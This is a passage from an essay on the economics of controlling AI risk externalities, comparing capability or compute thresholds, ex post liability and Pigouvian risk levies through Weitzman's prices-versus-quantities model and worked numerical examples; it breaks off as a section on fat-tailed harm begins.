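# Designation thresholds, liability and taxes as ways to control the external risks of AI

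## AI risk as an external cost, and three ways to correct it

An external cost, or negative externality, is a cost that an activity imposes on people who take no part in it. A factory that dumps its waste into a river saves the cost of treating it, while people who fish downstream lose their catch. The textbook remedy, associated with the economist A. C. Pigou, is to make whoever causes the cost pay it.

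Advanced artificial intelligence raises the same problem. A company that builds a powerful model earns revenue, and its customers get useful work done. If a criminal uses the model to break into a hospital's computers, the damage falls on the hospital and its patients, who may never have dealt with the company. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, calls this the core policy problem of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. Developers create risks that other people bear, including risks as severe as a model helping terrorists acquire a biological weapon. The *risk externality* is the expected harm to third parties that a developer creates but does not pay for.

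Governments have three main ways to respond. They can set a threshold above which a model counts as dangerous and its developer takes on extra duties. They can make developers pay for harm after it happens. Or they can tax developers in advance for the harm a model is likely to do. Under ideal conditions it makes no difference which they pick, and most of the argument is about how far AI is from those conditions.

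### Why a developer takes too few precautions

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that could cause an accident costing outsiders $1 billion. The developer can buy safeguards (testing, monitoring, filters against misuse) in units of $10 million. Write *q* for the safeguard level, *C(q)* for what it costs, *p(q)* for the chance of the accident and *h* for the harm if it happens. Expected harm is the chance times the size, *p(q)h*. With invented figures:

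| Safeguard level *q* | Cost *C(q)* | Chance of accident *p(q)* | Expected harm *p(q)h* | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 5% | $50m | $50m |
| 1 | $10m | 3% | $30m | $40m |
| 2 | $20m | 1.5% | $15m | $35m |
| 3 | $30m | 1% | $10m | $40m |

Two units are best for society, since a third would cost $10 million and prevent only $5 million of expected harm. But the developer pays only for the safeguards, so its own costs are lowest if it buys none. Fear of bad publicity may not change much. If an accident would also cost the developer $100 million in lost business, the first unit of safeguards would cost $10 million and reduce its expected loss by 2% of that $100 million, or $2 million.

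Developers do take precautions, but the claim is that they take too few. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) makes this gap precise with a formal model of one developer and *N* households. Let *v* be what the AI model is worth to a customer and *e* the harm that each additional user is expected to do to each household. A planner who counts everyone's losses releases the AI model to the whole population at once only if *v* ≥ (*N* + χ)*e*. The developer does so whenever *v* ≥ χ*e*, where χ is 0 if the developer feels none of the harm and 1 if it suffers as much as a single household. With a million households and χ equal to 1, the developer tolerates about a million times as much harm per household as the planner before holding back.

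A developer in this model still runs a limited trial when its own share of the harm looks large enough. Guerreiro and colleagues interpret Project Glasswing, the restricted release of Claude Mythos that the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026, as such a trial. But there is still a range of risks at which the developer releases its system and the planner would not.

The risk of a catastrophe may not deter a developer from deploying AI, even if the developer would be harmed too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two firms racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, with a probability π that deployment goes safely and a loss *D* to everyone if it does not. The expected loss, (1 − π)*D*, is the same for the leader and the follower, so it cancels out when a firm compares leading with following. Increasing *D* therefore does not slow the race. A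 penalty that only the deploying firm pays does not cancel out, and a larger penalty means the technology must be more valuable before a firm will deploy it. The result depends on waiting being worth little to either firm, which is a strong assumption outside a close race.

### Customers, and research that everyone can copy

Harm to paying customers differs from harm to bystanders because customers can respond. Shavell (2008) explains in *Liability for Accidents* that if customers know how risky products are, they pay less for riskier ones, which gives sellers the right incentive to improve safety even without liability. Weil (2025) likewise argues in *The Case for AI Liability* that injured AI users can switch to a competitor or demand compensation, while bystanders lack that leverage.

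The market's correction depends on what customers know and how easily they can act on it. Guerreiro and colleagues use the term "internalities" for cases where an AI system exploits its users' biases and leads them to make choices that harm them. Users who overlook that harm do not lower the price they are willing to pay. Business customers can face a different problem. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models one AI provider and the firms that build on its system. In some conditions, the firms as a group would be willing to pay the provider to invest more in safety than it does, but the market does not produce that investment. This collective-action problem among paying customers can arise even when no bystanders are involved.

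Safety research is subject to another market failure. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, describes such research as a public good because one laboratory's use of an idea leaves no less of it for the others, and its discoverer can hardly stop them from using it once it is out. For example, a new technique might cost $25 million to develop and cut expected harm by $10 million at each of five companies. The total benefit would be $50 million, but a company liable for all the harm it caused would save only its own $10 million, so none of the five would develop the technique alone. As Weil stresses, full liability does encourage companies to look for new safety methods, but it rewards them only up to the amount they save on their own models. Prizes, public subsidies and philanthropy address the problem more directly.

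AI can also benefit outsiders, and some people conclude that developers should be charged for only part of the harm they cause. Weil replies that governments can subsidise beneficial work directly with grants, tax credits and prizes. Undercharging developers for harm is a poorly targeted subsidy because it gives the most to those who create the most risk. It makes sense only if charging them in full would prevent more outside benefit than harm, and if no better-targeted reward is available. This seems right, though nobody has good numbers for either side of the comparison.

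### Three instruments on two axes

A *designation threshold* is a criterion, set by law or by a regulator, that determines which models or developers carry extra duties. It might be based on what a model can do in tests or on the computing power used to train it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The extra duties, such as testing or security, raise the safeguard level, rather than the threshold itself.

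*Ex post liability* is a duty to pay damages after harm occurs. Under *strict liability*, the developer pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Under *negligence*, it pays only if it took less than reasonable care. Economists model reasonable care as a level of safeguards set by a court. Courts usually apply negligence and keep strict liability mostly for unusually dangerous activities. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger.

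A *risk levy* is a charge that the developer pays in advance, scaled to the harm its model is likely to cause. It is a Pigouvian tax on risk, so the developer owes it even if the model never causes any harm.

One way to sort these tools is by when they apply. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, distinguishes three points at which the law can intervene: before an act, after the act but regardless of harm, and after harm. An inspector who keeps a restaurant closed until it passes a safety check intervenes before the act. A fine for opening a hotel without sprinklers comes after the act, whether or not there is a fire. For AI, the important distinction is between rules that apply whether or not harm occurs and rules that apply only after it does.

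The other axis is what the rule fixes. A *quantity instrument* fixes the level of safeguards or activity and lets the cost fall where it may. A *price instrument* fixes what a unit of risk costs and leaves developers to decide how much of it to remove. Put together, the two axes give four boxes:

| | Fixes a level | Fixes a price |
|---|---|---|
| Applies whether or not harm occurs | Designation threshold and its duties; fine for breaching a duty | Risk levy; insurance premium that tracks risk |
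| Applies only after harm | Negligence | Strict liability; fine scaled to the harm done |

Negligence and the threshold both compare a developer's conduct with a standard, but they differ in when that conduct is checked. An agency ordinarily checks compliance with a regulation whether or not there has been an accident, while a court looks at care only after one. For this reason, Shavell (2013), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, finds negligence cheaper to enforce.

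A fine can fall into any of three boxes, depending on how it is set. A fine for skipping a required test enforces a level if it is high enough that nobody chooses to pay it. If the fine instead equals the expected harm from skipping the test, it works like a levy, because a developer that would save more than the fine by skipping the test will skip it and pay. A fine scaled to actual damage resembles strict liability, except that the money goes to the state.

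An insurance premium is a price that a developer pays before any harm occurs. Shavell shows that if insurers can see how careful their client is and charge fair rates, the premium equals *p(q)h*, the same as an ideal levy. But insurers base premiums on the damages their client might owe, so *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats the reach of liability as the limit on how much insurance can regulate. Weil and Arnold (2025) corrected the state's advisers on this point in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, arguing that without liability behind it, insurance will probably not make AI companies bear the costs they impose on others.

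The timing axis concerns when the law acts, though a developer may respond much earlier. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts licensing and testing before release as prevention. It puts tort liability (the law of civil wrongs) partly under prevention and partly under responses after harm, because the prospect of paying damages later is a reason to be careful now. *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (Shavell, 1993) also classifies the tools by who sets the law in motion. Victims bring lawsuits, while thresholds and levies need a public agency.

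### When all the instruments give the same result

Returning to the developer in the table, we assume that the government knows every figure there, that the developer can pay any bill, and that every rule holds without exception. We also assume that the developer cares only about average costs, not how much they vary.

The simplest course is a mandate. The government finds the row with the lowest total cost and orders two units of safeguards, which cost the developer $20 million.

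Under a levy, the government lets the developer choose how many safeguards to adopt and charges it *p(q)h*, so each percentage point of accident risk costs the developer $10 million. The first unit of safeguards removes two points and saves $20 million, and the second removes one and a half and saves $15 million. The developer stops at two units because the third would save only $5 million, less than it costs.

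The charge works only if it varies with the risk. A flat $50 million on every release would add $50 million to all four rows and leave zero safeguards the cheapest choice. Shavell (2010), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, proves more generally that a tax that does not depend on precautions induces none. The rate must also be high enough, because a low one leaves part of the externality unpriced, as *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns. At $6 million a point, the second unit of safeguards saves the developer $9 million but costs $10 million, so the developer stops at one.

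Strict liability replaces the certain charge with a chance of paying $1 billion. On average the developer faces the same bill, *C(q)* + *p(q)h*, which is also the total cost to society, so it picks the same two units. The government does not need to know *p(q)*, because a court only has to measure the harm.

Negligence also leads the developer to take two units of care if the court sets reasonable care at that level. With two units, the developer spends $20 million and owes no damages, whereas with one unit it would spend $10 million and expect to pay $30 million in damages.

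The policies differ in how they affect the decision to release a model at all. Suppose the model is worth $30 million to the developer and its customers together, before any spending on safeguards. Its full social cost is $35 million even with the best safeguards, so the developer should not release it. Under a levy or strict liability, the developer faces the whole $35 million and gives up the project. Under negligence, it faces only $20 million and goes ahead. This is the flaw Shavell identifies in the negligence rule, which controls care but leaves the amount of activity too high. A safeguard mandate alone has the same flaw. To match a levy or strict liability, the government must also decide which models may be released, which it can do if it has full information.

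A complete mandate, a levy and strict liability all reach the *first best*, the outcome that a fully informed planner would choose. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model of AI, a tax on actual damage, a tax on expected damage and a rule of trial followed by approval or withdrawal also all lead to the planner's decision when the developer and society hold the same beliefs about risk. The mandate, the levy and strict liability differ in who bears the remaining $15 million of expected harm. Strict liability compensates the victims, a levy gives the money to the state, and a mandate leaves the victims with their losses.

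For the choice between liability and regulation, Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four things that matter in practice: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether anyone will sue, and what administration costs. With AI, and with levies added to the choice, the conditions that separate the instruments are these:

- Uncertain costs: the regulator does not know what safeguards cost developers, the problem behind Martin Weitzman's 1974 comparison of prices and quantities.
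- Steep harm: the harm that one more unit of safeguards avoids changes quickly as the safeguard level changes.
- Insolvency: the damages exceed what the developer can pay.
- Untraceable harm: victims cannot show which model or which developer hurt them.
- Disagreement about risk: developers and regulators hold different beliefs about how dangerous a model is.

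## Setting a price or setting a level when costs are uncertain

The instruments matched in that example because the government knew every figure in the table. A real agency knows less than the developer about what safeguards cost. The developer can see how many engineers a misuse filter needs and how many paying customers it puts off, though it learns some of this only by building the filter. When costs are uncertain, setting a price and setting a level produce different amounts of safety.

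*Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) shows when setting a price works better than setting a level, and when it works worse. Its examples are pollution and factory planning, but the model covers anything a regulator wants more of. Because the model measures benefits rather than harms, it deals with clean air rather than pollution, and the equivalent for AI is safeguards rather than risk.

### Weitzman's model

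A developer provides an amount *q* of safeguards. The benefit to society, *B(q)*, is the harm they prevent. The cost is *C(q, θ)*, where θ (theta) stands for what the developer will learn about costs but the regulator does not know when it writes the rule. Each additional unit of safeguards prevents less harm and costs more than the one before it.

If the regulator knew θ, it could order the level at which one more unit would cost as much as the harm it would prevent. It could get the same result by charging that amount for each missing unit.

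A regulator that does not know θ has to pick one number and keep it for a while. If it fixes a quantity, the best choice is the level at which the expected benefit of the next unit (the marginal benefit) equals its expected cost (the marginal cost), and the developer provides that level whatever the costs turn out to be. If it fixes a price, the developer adds safeguards until the next unit would cost more than the price. Weitzman treats marginal cost and marginal benefit as straight lines near the target. The best price is then the expected marginal cost at the best quantity, and both rules produce the same average level of safeguards. But under a price, the developer provides less when safeguards turn out to be expensive and more when they are cheap.

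Four symbols are enough to compare the rules:

- σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about marginal cost.
- *C''* is the slope of marginal cost, meaning how much more each unit of safeguards costs than the last.
- *B''* is the slope of marginal benefit. It is negative, because each unit avoids less harm than the last, and its size is the steepness of the harm curve.
- Δ is the advantage of the best price over the best quantity, in money.

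Suppose the next unit costs α more than the regulator expected. A developer facing a price cuts its safeguards by α/*C''*. Over good and bad surprises together, this flexibility saves an average of σ²/(2*C''*) in costs. It also makes the level of safety uneven, and that does damage, because falling a unit below the target adds more harm than going a unit above it removes. The average damage is σ²/(2*C''*²) times the steepness of the harm curve. Since *B''* is negative, adding the two effects gives

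Δ = σ²/(2*C''*) + σ²*B''*/(2*C''*²) = σ²(*B''* + *C''*) / (2*C''*²)

Setting a price works better than setting a quantity when the marginal cost curve is steeper than the marginal benefit curve, and worse when it is flatter. Greater uncertainty about costs increases the loss from choosing the wrong instrument but does not change which one is better.

Suppose the regulator expects the next unit at the target to cost $10 million, but it is equally likely to cost $12 million or $8 million, so σ² = 4. Each further unit costs $2 million more than the last, so *C''* = 2. Under a $10 million price, the developer drops one unit if costs are high and adds one if they are low. A regulator who could see the costs would also adjust the number of units, but by an amount that depends on the harm curve.

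| | Flatter harm curve (*B''* = −1) | Steeper harm curve (*B''* = −6) |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal cut when the next unit costs $12m | 0.67 units | 0.25 units |
| Actual cut under a fixed quantity | none | none |
| Actual cut under a $10m price | 1 unit | 1 unit |
| Expected loss under a fixed quantity | $0.67m | $0.25m |
| Expected loss under a fixed price | $0.17m | $2.25m |
| Advantage of the price, Δ | $0.5m | −$2m |

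Losses grow with the square of the gap from the ideal adjustment. With the flatter curve, the price overshoots by a third of a unit, while the fixed quantity is off by two-thirds. With the steeper curve, the ideal adjustment is small, so a developer who responds to the price by cutting a whole unit goes much too far. Weitzman's extreme case is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Too few planes would be a disaster and extra ones would be useless, so it is better to order the number needed than to set a price and rely on enough planes being offered.

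A price can also go badly wrong when harm is not steep. If *C''* is 0.5 instead of 2, a $2 million surprise moves the developer by four units, and Δ with the flatter harm curve falls from 0.5 to −4. Δ can become hugely negative if either the harm curve is very steep or marginal cost is nearly flat, but hugely positive only under a narrow combination of slopes. Weitzman therefore expects planners who are unsure of the slopes to lean towards quantities, which are "better for avoiding very bad planning mistakes".

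Weitzman adds a term for regulators who are unsure how strongly firms will respond to a price. If δ² is the variance of that response, scaled so that the average response is 1, the damage from uneven safety becomes (1 + δ²) times as large. With the flatter harm curve, the price has no advantage left once δ² reaches 1. No government has charged AI developers for missing safeguards, so any estimate of their response would be rough.

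### Why uncertainty about harm drops out

The formula has no term for uncertainty about benefits, which is surprising for AI, where people disagree far more about the harm than about the cost of a filter. The term is absent because the developer does not respond to news about harm to outsiders under either rule. It responds only to its own costs and to the price or the order, which stay the same. If harm turns out worse than expected, safeguards are too low under both rules, by the same amount on average.

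Suppose the benefit of the next unit in the worked case is also uncertain, with a variance of 4, and unrelated to costs. With the flatter harm curve, this raises the expected loss under each rule by $0.67 million, to $1.33 million and $0.83 million, so the gap is still $0.5 million. Adar and Griffin (1976), in *Uncertainty and the Choice of Pollution Control Instruments*, likewise found that taxes, standards and auctioned pollution rights give the same expected surplus when only the damage is uncertain.

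Uncertainty about how dangerous AI is does not by itself favor a threshold over a tax. This holds even if the regulator is also unsure how steep the harm curve is, provided that uncertainty about harm is independent of uncertainty about costs. If uncertainty about the danger raises expected harm, it may justify a stricter threshold or a higher tax, whichever the government uses.

### Several developers

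Weitzman's basic model has one producer. With *n* similar producers whose safeguards substitute for one another, uneven safety does less damage, because one firm's expensive year can coincide with another's cheap one. The damage term is multiplied by ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*, where ρ (rho) is the correlation between the firms' cost surprises. With the steeper harm curve and five developers, Δ rises from −2 to 0.4 if the cost surprises are uncorrelated, which makes the price the better choice. If ρ is 0.8, Δ is about −1.5 and the quantity is still better.

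Frontier developers' costs seem closer to the correlated case, since they train similar models on similar chips. A new way of tricking models into ignoring their restrictions tends to raise costs for all of them at once.

Different developers' safeguards may not be good substitutes for one another. Good safeguards on most models do little to stop a criminal who needs only one badly guarded model. This matters if a government lets one developer skip safeguards by paying another to do more. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* extends Weitzman's model to such trades and finds that tradable quantities are never the most efficient instrument when the goods are complements, meaning that each is worth more when there is more of the other.

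### What the quantity could be for AI

The slopes of marginal benefit and marginal cost depend on which quantity the law regulates. If a regulator could measure expected harm directly, a price would always be better than a fixed level, because each dollar of expected harm removed is worth a dollar, however much has already been removed, and *B''* is therefore zero. The levy in the earlier example was a price on expected harm. A fixed payment per unit of safeguards would have failed there, because every unit cost $10 million and *C''* was therefore zero. The developer would have bought no safeguards if the payment were below $10 million per unit, and as many as it could if the payment were higher.

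Regulators cannot measure expected harm directly, so they have to use something that comes earlier in the chain.

**Safeguards** are the most natural choice, but they are hard to put on a continuous scale. Weitzman discusses this problem in a footnote about open-pit mines, where it is hard to measure how much pollutant seeps into the ground, but an inspector can check whether the mine has installed a given technology. When a pass-fail check is much cheaper than continuous measurement, a price may be at a disadvantage from the start, whatever the slopes are. This is often true of AI safeguards. For example, an inspector can more easily confirm that a developer encrypts its model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) than estimate how much theft the encryption prevents.

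Safeguards can also come in large, indivisible units. Weitzman notes in another footnote that without the usual convexity assumptions, such as rising marginal costs, there may be no price that produces the level the regulator wants. Suppose a secure computing facility costs $15 million and a second layer of protection, which can share its staff, costs only $5 million more. The facility avoids $30 million of expected harm and the second layer avoids $3 million, so the facility alone gives the largest net benefit. If the regulator offers a price below $10 million per safeguard, the developer adds neither, and if the price is above $10 million, it adds both. The regulator can get the facility alone by ordering it.

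**Users** or use are easier to count. If each additional user adds about the same expected harm, a price works well. One such price would be a token tax, charged on the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes this tax as a surcharge on model use at the point of sale. The proposal is meant to protect government revenue and living standards from automation, but the same token count could be used to price misuse.

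If a catastrophe can happen only once and each user independently has a one-in-a-million chance of causing it, the first million users create a 63% chance of catastrophe and the second million add only 23 percentage points. Cutting the number of users from two million to one million therefore does much less good than cutting it from one million to zero. This violates Weitzman's assumption that each further reduction brings less benefit than the last. As a result, a moderate limit on users can be worse than either a very small release or an unrestricted one.

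**Compute**, the processing power that goes into a model, is the easiest to measure. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues for governing compute because it is detectable, excludable (someone can stop others from using it) and quantifiable, and because its supply chain is concentrated. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) mentions a tax on the number of arithmetic operations each company uses, though the tax is meant to penalise inefficiency.

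Compute is less closely tied to harm, however, because two models with the same training compute can differ greatly in what they can do and in how well their developers guard them. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* warns that a poor proxy leads to undertaxing harmful activity or overtaxing useful activity, and that the choice of tax base affects behaviour. For instance, taxing a data centre's electricity encourages it to use less, while taxing its reserved capacity encourages steadier demand. Developers can also lower a model's measured compute through distillation, in which they train a small model on the outputs of a large one. A count of only the small model's training run leaves out the compute used to train the large one. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) therefore recommends counting all the compute that a developer uses to produce the final system.

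The cost of limiting compute is mostly the profit that a developer gives up by training a smaller model. If a developer expects each further batch of compute to be worth about as much as the last, *C''* is small, and a small error in the price will change the size of training runs a lot. That would favour a cap. Nobody has measured *C''* for frontier models, and the developers who could estimate it have reasons not to share their estimates.

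**Capability** is more closely tied to harm than compute is. Harm could rise steeply with capability if a small gain turns a model that explains an attack into one that carries it out, and a steep harm curve favours setting a level rather than a price. The next section covers how steep the curve is. Capability tests are also often pass-fail, which favours a level too.

A rule can also control the pace of development. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) applies Weitzman's idea to proposals for slowing AI when nobody knows how productive safety research will be. Each rule fixes one outcome and leaves another uncertain. If safety research goes slowly, a ceiling on risk delays the release, while a deadline makes the release riskier.

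### When one surprise raises both harm and cost

So far the cost of safeguards and the harm they avoid have moved independently. Weitzman allows for a connection in a footnote, and Stavins (1996), in *Correlated Uncertainty and Policy Instrument Choice*, examines how much it matters. If cov is the covariance between the surprise in marginal cost and the surprise in marginal benefit, the formula becomes

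Δ = σ²(*B''* + *C''*) / (2*C''*²) − cov/*C''*

A positive covariance between the cost of safeguards and the harm they avoid favours setting a level over setting a price. Under a price, the developer cuts safeguards when they become expensive, which is also when they tend to avoid the most harm.

With the flatter harm curve, the price had an advantage of $0.5 million. Suppose a model turns out to be unexpectedly good at finding flaws in software. The next unit of safeguards now costs $2 million more, because harmful requests are harder to tell from legitimate ones, but it also avoids $2 million more harm. The ideal level of safeguards therefore hasn't changed, and the fixed quantity is exactly right. Under the price, the developer cuts a unit because of the higher cost. If equally large surprises in the other direction are just as likely, the covariance between the cost and the avoided harm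 is 4, and the price's advantage, Δ, falls from 0.5 to −1.5.

A much weaker link would cancel the price's advantage. The covariance only has to reach 1, as it does if each $2 million surprise in cost comes with a $0.5 million surprise in the harm avoided. With the steeper harm curve, a price would become better than a level only if harm fell by more than $2 million whenever cost rose by $2 million. Stavins similarly concludes that, with plausible values, correlation can overturn a recommendation for a price but seems less likely to overturn one for a level.

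There are good reasons to think the covariance is positive for AI. Safety research uses the same compute as work on new capabilities, so a breakthrough that makes larger training runs more profitable also makes it more expensive to set compute aside for safety. The same breakthrough makes the resulting models more dangerous. But the covariance depends on how much harm the next unit of safeguards avoids. A capability that makes a model more dangerous and also makes filters useless raises total harm without raising the value of more filtering.

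Some surprises would move the cost of safeguards and the harm they prevent in opposite directions, which favours a price. Better models could do more of the testing themselves, lowering the cost of safeguards just as the danger grew. *Prices vs. Quantities: Robust Regulation* (2026) points to another possibility: inventors with limited time may have to choose between making harm cheaper to prevent and making it less damaging. For AI, effort spent patching the world's software would leave less for improving misuse filters, so safeguards would stay expensive while the harm they prevent fell. On balance, a positive covariance seems more likely during a burst of capability gains, but this is only a judgement.

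Lasting cost shocks weaken the case for setting a price. The usual argument for taxing greenhouse gases is that damage depends on a stock built up over decades, which one year's emissions barely change, so marginal damage is roughly constant within a year. Parsons and Taschini (2011) show that this argument requires every cost shock to be temporary, because a permanent one changes emissions year after year. Stavins (2019), in *The Future of U.S. Carbon-Pricing Policy*, adds that persistent technology shocks create a positive correlation between marginal benefits and marginal costs, which weakens or even reverses the case for a price. Surprises about AI capabilities are usually permanent too, so a regulator who looked only at the next few months could badly underestimate how far safeguards would drift under a fixed price.

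### A charge that matches the harm curve

Weitzman compares one fixed price with one fixed quantity. Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, object that a government need not restrict itself to one fixed price. Income tax rates rise with income, and the charge for missing safeguards could likewise rise with the number missing.

With the steeper harm curve, the government could charge $10 million per unit at the target and raise the rate by $6 million for each unit that the developer falls short. If safeguards turn out to be expensive, their marginal cost at the target is $12 million. The developer then cuts safeguards by a quarter of a unit, where the marginal cost and the charge are both $11.5 million. This is the ideal cut, so the loss is zero, compared with $2.25 million under the fixed price and $0.25 million under the fixed quantity.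 The same method solves the problem of the secure facility. A developer that saves $30 million in charges by building the facility and $3 million by adding the second layer will build the facility without the second layer.

Kaplow and Shavell extend the argument to uncertain harm. A benevolent dictator who knew the developer's costs but not the harm would choose the safeguards that minimise cost plus expected harm. If the government charges the developer the expected harm at each level of safeguards, the developer minimises the same sum and so makes the same choice. No rule can do better without more information about the harm. A fixed quantity is a crude version of such a schedule, with no charge for developers who meet the standard and a prohibitive charge for those who do not.

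The schedule also takes less knowledge to write. The government needs only the expected harm curve, whereas finding the best single price or quantity also requires an estimate of how costs might vary. A government that charges for missing safeguards also learns something about costs from how firms respond, which it would not learn by ordering a level.

This is a strong objection to using Weitzman's formula as a general argument for thresholds. In *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, Zvi Mowshowitz suggests such a tax on AI training runs, which would rise more than proportionally with model size, compute and data.

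Weitzman conceded in 1974 that there was no strong reason to consider only two signals, a price and a level, but defended them as simple and familiar. In *Optimal Rewards for Economic Regulation*, Weitzman (1978) considers richer schedules and accepts that the ideal reward for a firm is in a sense the whole expected benefit curve. But benefits usually depend on what all the firms do. If criminals can choose between two AI models, the value of better safeguards on one depends on the safeguards on the other, so its developer's bill would depend on them too. Weitzman doubts that a regulator could make a firm pay according to things it does not control. He finds that if each firm's payment must depend only on its own conduct, the best scheme combines a price with a penalty for missing a target.

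Kaplow and Shavell answer that firms would soon learn to predict their bills, much as they predict the price of materials. Kaplow (2010), in *Taxes, Permits, and Climate Change*, adds that the government could publish the schedule once and use it to set each year's rate automatically, as it does when it adjusts tax brackets for inflation. This would leave less room for lobbying over each change. The approach works better for a gas that accumulates over decades than for frontier AI, where a handful of firms may release only a few generations of models before the schedule is out of date. Weitzman also points out that firms take any regulation seriously only if it stays in place for some time, and that they cannot undo the investments they make under it.

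The schedule also works less well when costs and harm are correlated. Kaplow and Shavell think the two are usually unrelated, since the way a pollutant affects the human body has little to do with the technology for filtering it. That is less plausible for AI, where one advance can affect both. *The choice of environmental policy instruments under correlated uncertainty* (Shrestha, 2001) shows that, with correlation, a tax equal to expected harm can do worse than a fixed price or a fixed quantity. In the case where cost and harm rise together by $2 million, a developer on the flatter curve would cut 0.67 units when it should cut none, for a loss of $0.67 million. The fixed quantity would cause no loss. Kaplow and Shavell are still right that some other schedule would do at least as well as the quantity. But to find it, the government has to estimate how costs vary and how they move with harm,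 which removes much of the schedule's advantage in simplicity.

A regulator may also care how a rule performs when the estimates behind it are wrong. *Prices vs. Quantities: Robust Regulation* lets the regulator choose any schedule and assumes that each unit of harm reduction is worth the same amount. It finds that a regulator who wants a rule to be robust to uncertainty about both costs and benefits should choose a quantity, although Weitzman's formula would favour a price because *B''* is zero. This does not conflict with Kaplow and Shavell's result, which applies to a regulator who wants the best outcome on average.

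The most serious difficulty for AI is measurement, because a charge can match the harm curve only if the government observes whatever the harm depends on. Shavell, one of the schedule's two proponents, later emphasised in *The Corrective Tax versus Liability* that including every variable that significantly affects expected harm in a tax would typically be impractical. In *Optimal Indirect Regulation of Externalities*, Kang (2024) studies a government that cannot tax an externality directly and has to tax a related good whose units do different amounts of harm. Kang finds that bans and mandates can be the best policy even if that tax can take any shape. A steeply rising tax on training compute would have this measurement problem. It would discourage the largest training runs, but a developer with excellent safeguards would pay the same tax as a developer with none if they used the same amount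 of compute.

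## When harm is steep, fat-tailed or irreversible

A catastrophe can be enormous even when the harm curve is roughly flat, meaning that each further unit of safeguards avoids about the same amount of expected harm as the last. This weakens a common argument for AI thresholds, which infers that the harm curve must be steep because a catastrophe would be enormous. The argument then applies Weitzman's formula, which favours fixing a level of safeguards over setting a price when the curve is steep.

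The formula's linear marginal benefit also suits only harm that builds up gradually. People who fear a catastrophe usually picture safeguards that either hold, or fail and let the whole loss happen at once.

### A cliff whose position is known, and one whose position is not

Suppose a catastrophe costing $50 billion will happen unless safeguards reach a certain level. Each unit of safeguards costs more than the last, and at level *q* the next unit costs about *q* billion dollars. Every unit will turn out to cost either $1 billion more or $1 billion less than this, with equal probability. The developer will find out which, but the regulator has to write the rule before anyone knows.

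If tests show that the cliff lies between 5.5 and 6.5 units, the regulator can order 6.5 units and remove all the harm. A price does worse because, at $6.5 billion a unit, a developer with high costs stops at 5.5 units and the catastrophe happens. To get that developer to 6.5 units, the regulator has to charge $7.5 billion a unit, and then a developer with low costs buys 8.5 units, two more than necessary.

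If the cliff is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 units, each additional unit has a one-in-ten chance of preventing the catastrophe and so avoids $5 billion of expected harm. At a price of $5 billion per unit, the developer buys four units when they are expensive and six when they are cheap, which is what a planner who knew the costs would choose.

| | Cliff between 5.5 and 6.5 units | Cliff between 0 and 10 units |
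|---|---|---|
| Expected harm avoided by one more unit | $50bn inside the band, none outside | $5bn throughout |
| Best fixed level | 6.5 units | 5 units |
| Best price per unit | $7.5bn | $5bn |
| Average advantage of the price | −$6.5bn | $0.5bn |

The catastrophe is equally severe in both columns, but it is much more likely in the second, where a 50% chance of it remains on average under both the price and the fixed level. With these costs and a band centred on 6 units, the price does better than the fixed level once the band is nearly 6 units wide.

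The case for a fixed level gets stronger as regulators learn where the danger begins. A capability threshold is well justified if tests can show that a model is close to that point. Without such tests, the severity of the harm alone is no reason to prefer a threshold to a levy. Misuse may also have no single point where harm jumps. Attackers differ in skill, so each improvement in a model makes a few more of them dangerous, and total harm rises gradually even if each attacker either succeeds completely or fails.

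*Climate Change Catastrophes* (Pizer, 2003) compares carbon taxes with emission limits in a model of the world economy with more than a thousand possible futures. Damage in the model depends on warming raised to some power. With a power of 2, damage builds gradually, and the best tax yields $138 billion of net benefit, against $20 billion for the best limit. The tax stays ahead until the power reaches 6, where six degrees of warming destroys almost half of world output. With a power of 12, warming does little harm up to three degrees and ruins the economy beyond four. The limit then beats the tax by more than $600 billion, but both policies yield over $34 trillion, so the difference is less than 2%. Across all the damage curves studied, the limit never beat the tax by more than 10%.

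Pizer got these results with the threshold fixed at three degrees, which favours limits. When Pizer let the threshold vary by several degrees either way, the expected damage curve smoothed out and came close to the gradual one.

The limit gained so little partly because avoiding ruin is worth so much that either policy captures nearly all of the benefit. Another reason is that the limit applied to emissions, and nobody knows exactly how much warming a tonne of carbon causes. The limit therefore had to be strict enough for the worst case, which made it too strict in most others. Taxes are usually criticized for the same problem. A cap on training compute also has it, because compute is only loosely tied to harm.

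Still, $600 billion is a large sum. Pizer's tax also prevents ruin only because the government can raise it high enough, to more than $500 a tonne by 2060, and because firms respond as the model predicts. We can only guess how AI developers would respond to a levy, so a price could fall further behind than it did in Pizer's simulations.

### Fat tails

The cliff example assumed a catastrophe of known size. Nobody knows how large the losses from the worst AI accidents would be, and the result of the calculation can depend most on how quickly the probability of a loss falls as its size grows.

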